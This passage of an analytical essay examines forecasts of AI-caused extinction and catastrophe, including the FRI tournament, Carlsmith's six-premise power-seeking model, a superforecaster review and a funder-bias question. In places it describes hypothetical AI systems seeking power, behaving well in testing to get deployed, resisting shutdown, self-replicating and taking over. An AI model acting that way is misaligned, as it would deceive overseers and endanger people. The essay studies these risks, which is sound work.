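| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. They gave virtually the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids.

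The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave 95% confidence intervals for its medians, which describe uncertainty about a group's median answer, not about the future. By the usual method, the interval for 88 superforecasters runs roughly from the 35th to the 54th lowest answer, and the interval for 29 AI experts from the 10th to the 20th. The experts' median is therefore less stable. For extinction from any cause by 2100, a commenter on FRI's announcement calculated that the top of the interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters, and three to five times the bottom for the various groups of experts.

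Individual estimates covered a far wider range than these intervals, and neither group's median represents a consensus. The highest and lowest superforecaster estimates of AI extinction by 2100 were about a factor of 100 billion apart, and some people answered exactly zero. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

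FRI also looked separately at the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, the true risk may be lower than either headline figure.

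A good score for predicting other people's forecasts may only reflect having typical opinions, though. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an ordinary view scores well without much insight. Hadshar and FRI add that the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting what superforecasters would forecast. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

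The superforecasters still prioritised AI despite giving it a low probability of causing extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was a question about dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, where superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the final survey.

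### The arguments, and why few people changed their minds

Participants who gave low estimates often argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and others mentioned uncontacted tribes and remote islands. They argued that an AI system seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt down groups that posed no threat to it. These participants also expected governments to fight back, thought regulators would keep AI away from critical systems, and noted that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed.

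Participants who gave high estimates answered that AI had been improving faster than experts predicted, and that a system able to do AI research might improve itself very quickly. Such a system could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technology nobody has thought of yet. It might attack people to prevent them from shutting it down, or kill them as a side effect, for example by changing the atmosphere for its own purposes. They also thought that companies and armies would give AI control of important systems for efficiency, and that one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

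The logistical argument is much stronger against extinction than against catastrophe, because killing 10% of humanity would not require reaching people in remote places like the Sahara. It explains why a superforecaster might put the two probabilities far apart, but not why superforecasters gave 2.13% for catastrophe when the experts gave 12%.

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

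In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Under this assumption, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who responded, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so different expectations about when AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement.

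The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile. If they thought such an AI was at least 50% likely by 2070, their unconditional estimate should have been at least half of 1%, or 0.5%. They may have thought full replacement of human labour was much less likely than the "advanced AI" they expected by 2060, but the mismatch is still a reason not to treat 0.38% as the output of a careful model.

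Months of argument changed the forecasts little. Between the first stage and the end, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the change was statistically significant if the forecasts were treated as independent, but he warned against relying on that because participants talked to one another and followed the same news.

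The median estimates of both the superforecasters and the worried experts fell during the tournament, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was designed to spread alarm.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the report, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that when people face little risk of embarrassment, they look for evidence that confirms their view. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes later.

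### What could have raised the experts' estimate

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts therefore belonged to the movement that has done most to promote concern about AI, and probably had friendships, and in some cases salaries, that depended on that concern.

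A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much this could matter. If the 42% applies to the AI experts too, about 12 of the 29 had attended a meetup. If all 12 gave answers above the median, removing them would make the ninth lowest of the original 29 answers the new median. Given how the answers were spread, that would be around 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The real effect is surely smaller, since attending a meetup does not perfectly predict a high estimate, and some people attend because they already know the subject and find it worrying. But selection could in principle account for most of the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

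A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed another form of selection. Spending months debating existential risk with strangers is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd choice for a busy academic, so the experts who agreed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The dropout rates, 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, suggest that many experts regretted joining, though lack of time explains the difference just as well.

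The briefing may also have raised estimates. It listed seven earlier estimates of the danger from AI, four of them exactly 5%. The experts began at a median of 6%, and the superforecasters, who saw the same list, began at 0.5%. If the list anchored the estimates, it influenced the experts much more.

Karger called the question of who the experts were "a very good criticism", and accepted that the organisers recruited them somewhat ad hoc, that some had ties to effective altruism, and that they were younger than people might expect. But Karger pointed out that the most worried experts may have stayed away to spend their time reducing the risk, which would have made the expert figure too low. Karger was less concerned about that, because the experts' answers resemble those in earlier surveys. The expert figure could still be too high, because people volunteer for those surveys too, and worried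 people may be more likely to reply.

The agreement about asteroids is a better defence of the experts, because if they were simply gloomy, or bad with small probabilities, they should have given higher estimates there too. But asteroids have a known historical frequency, which leaves much less room for temperament to affect the estimates. Across the human-made risks, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger thinks this may reflect a reasonable belief that the world is generally fragile, but concedes that excessive pessimism or optimism would produce the same pattern.

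### What could have lowered the superforecasters' estimate

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened. This works well for elections, but a new technology may have no similar events, and the method may then give an estimate that is far too low. The superforecasters also knew less about AI than the tournament's AI experts, and they made their last updates a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

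The discussion was supposed to make up for gaps in participants' knowledge, but several participants thought it was too limited to do so. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said feedback often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning was hard to remember. Another wanted to set up calls because comment threads were too slow for such complicated subjects. A third reported forecasters who put an event's probability by 2030 above its probability by 2050, which is impossible. One superforecaster wrote that people had mostly run out of arguments after a couple of weeks, and that many colleagues regarded recent AI progress as the usual hype and would not look closely enough to see why it might be different.

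Another participant believed that the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and a different one, who had found the tournament through a blog, said they had no relevant qualifications. Someone who had applied through the public call was more likely to end up among the experts, which is little better. These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was.

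Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, agreed that their quality varied. Some were excellent, and some resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that no earlier study had engaged experts and superforecasters as much on these risks, and that critics can always say participants should have spent longer. FRI later ran a smaller study to test whether more time would close the gap. Karger would ask fewer questions and give the debate more structure in a future tournament.

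The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% would probably have been lower if more of those who doubted the risks had taken part. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not serious. Others may have declined for the same reason without saying so.

Dropout affected both medians less than one would expect from the dropout rates. If 19% of the superforecasters left, about 72 stayed to the end, yet their published median covers 88 people. The median for AI experts covers 29 of the original 32. FRI must therefore have kept the last forecasts of people who left. Karger considers dropout a serious problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the final estimates.

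### Percentages and odds

In a separate survey of the public, the organisers asked 912 college graduates for the same probabilities. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the answers of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organisers then went back to the respondents with examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The AI estimate had been 2%, or 1 in 50, so it dropped by a factor of 600,000 without any new information about AI.

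The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which change mattered. When they later removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Those respondents may have been using whatever numbers the survey offered to mean "very unlikely", in which case neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a real estimate.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to the effect of the odds format, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If the odds format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of only 100, their 0.38% would become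 1 in 26,000.

By September 2024 FRI had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts. It had used percentages, which is the standard approach. If this biased the results at all, it probably made both groups' estimates too high. The organisers said the size of the effect surprised them, so they probably did not choose percentages to get alarming answers.

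## How far the estimates lay from the views of Open Philanthropy's staff

The popular argument about funder bias works only if the funder believed the risk was very different from 0.38%. Open Philanthropy's staff stated higher risks before FRI released the tournament's results in July 2023. But they rarely used the tournament's definition of risk, and some of their best-known statements were conditional or included no number.

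### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong goal would try to gain power and stop people from taking it back, because more power helps with almost any goal.

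He divided this worry into six premises about the years up to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
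4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%.

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone deployed a system, and thought companies would have legal and commercial reasons to fix them. But a system might behave well in testing so that people would release it, and a careless company might release it anyway. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the end of human control.

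Splitting a forecast into steps can bias it, because people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and every extra premise can only lower the product. Carlsmith repeated the exercise with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to the original six by then. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for that. His low and high assumptions gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. In May 2022, a month before the tournament began, he raised it to more than 10%.

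The background material for the tournament's AI questions mentioned Carlsmith's estimate. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Carlsmith's estimate and Toby Ord's 1 in 10 as the upper limit of reasonable opinion and had not wanted to go higher. If so, the briefing lowered the highest answers, though it may also have raised the lower ones.

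Carlsmith also raised the weak form of the funder bias charge against himself, more than two years before Politico's investigation. He wrote that the people he talked to most about these issues were "heavily selected for being concerned about them". He was too, having chosen to write the report and work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities, but said it was difficult.

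Carlsmith described the views in the report as his own, but he thanked Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Alexander Berger, Luke Muehlhauser and Asya Bergal, among others, for comments on earlier stages. Bergal therefore almost certainly knew of his estimate by the time the Long-Term Future Fund, which she chaired, helped pay for the tournament about three months later.

### Other staff, and the organisation

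Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, wrote of a "real and large risk" that AI systems would try to defeat humanity and succeed in a 2022 Cold Takes post, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. In the same post, he rejected the view that humanity was doomed if advanced AI came soon. He was just as undecided in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), an interview released three weeks after the tournament's results. He said that if companies simply trained AI on whatever looked good to people, that "could totally go fine, and it could totally go disastrously". He also reminded listeners that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

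Cotra argued in a 2022 essay that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to train the most powerful systems they could, by the most straightforward method and without specific countermeasures. Open Philanthropy later included the essay in a list of notable staff writing on AI. The argument is not an overall forecast above 50%, because one would first have to multiply by the chance that companies really behave like that.

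A contest gives a better idea of how much the staff differed. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, March 2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that would influence Open Philanthropy's views on two questions. The first was how likely artificial general intelligence was by 2043, and the second was how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it if it arrived by 2070. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. All the judges came from Open Philanthropy because, as Schukraft explained, outsiders would find it harder to represent its point of view.

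The judges' estimates on one panel varied tenfold, so Open Philanthropy had no single probability of catastrophe. It said in 2024 that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed. But the staff did share some assumptions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, referred to "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking". Even the least worried judge thought that advanced AI, if it came by 2070, had about a 1 in 20 chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and most people who believed that would want someone to spend money on the problem.

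### Different outcomes and different dates

Carlsmith's 5% is about 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and his later estimate of more than 10% is at least 26 times their figure. Neither ratio properly measures the disagreement, because the forecasts cover different outcomes and periods.

Carlsmith counted the permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe even if billions of people survived, but such an outcome would not count as extinction in the tournament. This difference in definitions makes the disagreement look larger than it is, perhaps much larger. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that even if AI systems took over the world, it was "really unclear" whether everyone would die, since those systems might have to give up very little to leave humans a nice life on Earth.

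The different end dates make the gap look smaller than it is. Carlsmith's forecast ends in 2070 and the tournament's in 2100, so the superforecasters gave a lower probability for a period that ends thirty years later. A straight line between their medians for 2050 (0.03%) and 2100 gives about 0.17% for 2070, and a constant rate of growth gives about 0.08%. With matching dates, Carlsmith's 5% would be roughly 30 to 60 times the superforecasters' figure.

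Carlsmith also considered only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, leaving out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. The tournament's question covered extinction caused by AI without that restriction, so comparing the estimates again makes the disagreement look smaller than it is.

The two forecasts alone are not enough to work out the net effect of these differences. That would require superforecasters to answer Carlsmith's own question, and Open Philanthropy paid for some to do so.

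### Superforecasters answer Carlsmith's question

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had started the review in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed that November. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 and disclosed that his employer, Open Philanthropy, had paid for them.

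Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered separately in September 2022. They then questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. The figures for both dates are medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters separately, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
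|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

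The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their final answers imply a 42% chance that people will be able to build these systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to make, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's answers.

The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree about what happens after someone deploys the systems. The superforecasters thought that people would usually prevent a trillion-dollar disaster and almost always recover from one. Their 5% for the fifth premise is an eighth of Carlsmith's 40%, the largest proportional difference in the table. The tournament's two groups disagreed about much the same thing.

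On the sixth premise, the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe if nearly all humans permanently lost power to AI, which seems odd at first. Carlsmith regarded this as largely a philosophical question, on which he saw less reason to defer to good forecasters. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their answers from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his.

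Their overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their six medians. The two figures don't have to match, because different people can be in the middle on different premises. But some individuals' own figures don't match either. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to about 0.007%, but that person's overall estimate was 5%. The conditional questions may have confused some people, or their overall estimates may have included routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

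The individual overall estimates collected in 2022 ranged from zero to 15%. Five of the 21 superforecasters gave 5% or more, and a sixth answered "20% or around 0%". The ten classed as AI experts had a median of about 0.15%, compared with about 0.35% for the others who gave an exact number. The groups are too small for this difference to mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that superforecasters give low estimates because they know too little about AI.

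On the same question and date, the superforecasters' final estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's original estimate and less than a tenth of the one he held from May 2022. That is a real disagreement, but far smaller than the factor of 30 to 60 that comes from matching only the dates. The broader definition of catastrophe probably explains most of the change. Some of it may also be because the two projects did not have the same group of forecasters, and because the reviewers made their last updates about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

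The contract also covered broader questions, including one nearly identical to the contest's. Assuming that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 6% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, by 2200, go extinct or have its potential drastically reduced. Open Philanthropy's contest judges had given 5% to 50%. The median superforecaster put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at 12%, and the judges put it at 10% to 45%. Both medians were therefore within the judges' ranges, near the low end.

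The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. Multiplied by the 6%, this implies at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, about six times the tournament's 0.38%. The 0.38% that people quote as the superforecasters' view of "AI risk" covers only extinction, the narrowest and most extreme outcome.

### Whether staff treated the low numbers as evidence

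Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not far. The arguments in their written reviews had not persuaded him much, and without better ones he was unsure how far to trust their numbers, especially on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. But he also thought that successful forecasters may be best at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to put into writing. If so, we should expect unpersuasive reviews even from forecasters whose numbers are good, which weakens his first reason for not moving further.

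His other reason was that he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. Probability theory supports him up to a point. Someone's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carlsmith began at 10%, thought the superforecasters 80% likely to come out below him, and would have risen to 14% if they had not. A low result should then have taken him down to 9%, because

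0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%

Carlsmith reasoned that a result he expected could justify only a small change in his view. He also accepted that if high numbers would have made him more confident, low numbers had to make him less so. The weak point is that he had not written down his expectation in advance, as he acknowledged, and results often feel predictable once we know them.

He treated the review as one of several reasons to be somewhat more sceptical of his own view. The others included the tournament and the fact that neither financial markets nor academic economists seemed to expect explosive growth from AI. He did not give a revised probability.

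Carlsmith's reaction is close to what we would expect if the weak form of the charge were true, and the funder knew the low estimates but trusted the people behind the high ones. We would also expect it from a sincere person who had thought about the problem for years and doubted that anyone could forecast fifty years ahead. It is therefore little evidence of whether selection had distorted his judgment.

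His colleagues publicly welcomed disagreement. In September 2023 Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The essay contest had drawn 135 entries, and most of the six winners argued that the danger was smaller or further off than people at Open Philanthropy tended to think. One winning essay was titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Schukraft added that the judges sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Readers asked how the essays had changed the judges' minds, but the announcement contained no new probabilities.

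A cynic could call this spending a cheap way to look open-minded. The contest prizes and the Good Judgment contract came to $456,000, about 3% of what Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation in spring 2023, and a funder can pay its critics that much without changing anything else it does. The low estimates were also no threat to its programme, because 1% was at the bottom of the range Carlsmith's assumptions produced, and Berger's case for working on AI never depended on a high probability.

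Even so, the Good Judgment review is better evidence than the tournament against the claim that Open Philanthropy buys alarming conclusions, because Open Philanthropy actually paid for the review. The superforecasters gave their first answers, with a median of 0.3%, about two months before FTX collapsed. If Open Philanthropy's staff had seen those answers, they took on the cost of a project already heading for an estimate far below that of their colleague Carlsmith. Carlsmith then published every forecaster's probabilities and linked to the reviews whose writers had agreed to make them public.

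In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Cotra discussed why people in a similar disagreement, over whether AI will transform the economy, fail to persuade each other. The doubters can say that believers expected every earlier technology to speed up growth, and were wrong. The believers can say that doubters always assume there will be bottlenecks, without checking how much each would slow things down. Each side has what Cotra called an "error theory", an explanation of the other side's mistake that lets it avoid engaging with the details. Carlsmith gave the superforecasters' numbers some weight as evidence instead of dismissing them in this way, though not enough to bring him close to their view.

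## The follow-up study that Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy also paid the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to study why forecasters disagree so much about AI. It recommended a $150,000 grant for a project to bring together people with very different estimates of the risk and identify the arguments behind them. FRI ran the project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported that eight weeks of discussion had hardly moved either side.

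This study tests the "doom funding" charge more directly than the tournament does, because Open Philanthropy, the funder that critics accuse of buying alarm, paid for it. But the skeptics' low estimate proves little here, because FRI chose participants whose estimates were already low. Nobody knew in advance whether the skeptics would change their minds after hearing the best case for worry, and a funder that wanted alarming conclusions would have hoped that they would.

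### The participants and the funder's part in the design

FRI recruited 22 people. Eleven were "skeptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and whose reasoning and willingness to collaborate had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven people were "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

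Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned group. FRI then searched more widely, but Rosenberg and colleagues say that staff had recommended or approved the domain experts in that group. Staff could therefore have raised the group's estimate by putting forward the most frightened people they knew. There is no sign that they did, and the group's first estimates ranged from 4% to 65%. Still, the group's median comes from people whom a worried funder considered good advocates, so we shouldn't read it as the opinion of AI experts in general.

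The staff also recommended the skeptics' reading, including material to accompany Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays. Experts from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency answered the skeptics' questions in three one-hour sessions. Karnofsky later commented on the report. The concerned participants did not get an equivalent course in skeptical arguments.

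There was a good reason to treat the groups differently. The superforecasters may never have encountered the strongest arguments for worrying about AI, which could explain the deadlock in the tournament, and the people most worried about AI were well placed to choose those arguments. This matters for the question of funder bias because the reading and the sessions, if they had any effect on the skeptics, should have raised their estimates.

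FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change those views. FRI staff moderated about 35 of the calls.

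The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world's population stayed below one million or its annual economic output stayed below $1 trillion. This definition is slightly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, but much narrower than what Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord meant by existential catastrophe, because it excludes cases where people survive but permanently lose control.

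Under the study's detailed rules, AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy's own researchers thought so. This is an odd arrangement for a study of disagreement with the funder's worldview, though it probably made no difference to forecasts about the year 2100.

### The estimates before and after

| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
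|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a fifth, so the concerned group's median was still about 170 times as high at the end. Five of the skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' mean fell while their median rose.

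In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Most of these changes can't be credited to the skeptics. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about regulation, while politicians and the public were reacting to OpenAI's GPT-4. One gave more weight to how many species had survived the arrival of humans, and another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive. The sixth gave no reason.

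Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group. The skeptics' estimate was about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe, which fits their argument that killing the last survivors would be very hard. But the two groups' medians still differed 32-fold, and the difficulty of killing survivors on remote islands can't explain that gap.

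If Open Philanthropy had hoped to convert the skeptics, the project failed. FRI reported both final medians in the first lines of its abstract, at a time when Open Philanthropy was also giving it about $2 million a year. This is stronger evidence than the tournament against the claim that the funder gets the conclusions it pays for. It would be stronger still if a lasting disagreement were not an acceptable result for a worried funder. The concerned group kept its 20% estimate through weeks of criticism, and anyone arguing that the risk is high can cite that number.

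### What might change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates. The groups and FRI's staff proposed about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes".

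A good crux has to be important and reasonably likely to surprise someone. For example, the skeptics would have been very alarmed if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, but they thought this so unlikely before 2030 that they expected to learn little from the question. The table gives medians for some of the more informative questions. For comparison, the starting medians were 0.10% and 25%.

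| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance it happens | Skeptics: risk if it does | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
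| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |

The question about self-replication did most to bring the two sides together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a pair they call Blake and Yael, who began at 0.20% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22.2% chance of a "yes", so the expected gap is

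0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point smaller than before, or roughly 5% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure and get 5.35%. Most of the expected agreement would come from the concerned group becoming less worried as years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing, and very little would come from skeptics becoming alarmed.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would not change their estimate at all if prominent AI safety researchers became much less worried, but the concerned group would find this one of the most reassuring things that could happen. FRI thinks the participants mostly assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only because of new evidence, rather than simply deferring to their friends.

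Watching what a few respected colleagues think is a reasonable way to form beliefs, but it matters for the weak form of the charge, that funders select people and questions. If people in a field form beliefs this way, a funder that affects who becomes respected can affect what the whole field believes, without anyone being dishonest. However, the superforecasters have the same habit, and they don't owe their standing to Open Philanthropy.

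We shouldn't rely too heavily on the conditional estimates. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 quick questions and about an hour on each of four others. After ten minutes considering the escalating AI disasters, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe if those disasters happened. After an hour, their median was 17%, below the estimate they had started with. The concerned group also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several of them then lowered their estimates because of policy news during the project.

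Open Philanthropy also funded a study of how to find better forecasting questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of extinction from AI. They used the interviews to write 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. On average, the questions due to be resolved by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). With only eight judges, the ratio is very uncertain.

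### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups had simply failed to engage with each other. In a survey at the end, both sides summarised the opposing arguments fairly well. The skeptics knew that the concerned group expected rapid progress, saw alignment as a hard technical problem and thought competition would make companies careless. The concerned group knew that the skeptics thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely steps.

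Their executive summary calls this "moderate evidence" against a failure of engagement, but their conclusion calls it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems right, because people can list an argument without appreciating how strong it is. A reader of FRI's announcement also noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

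Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement, with any single question due by 2030 accounting for perhaps 5% to 10% of it. This is partly because someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. FRI did not ask how people would react if several surprises happened together, so the combined effect of the short-run questions could be larger.

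There was much better evidence that the two groups had different expectations about the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics argued that many important tasks would still need humans even after AI surpassed them at most cognitive work, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

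FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in human well-being.

| At least one of these outcomes because of AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

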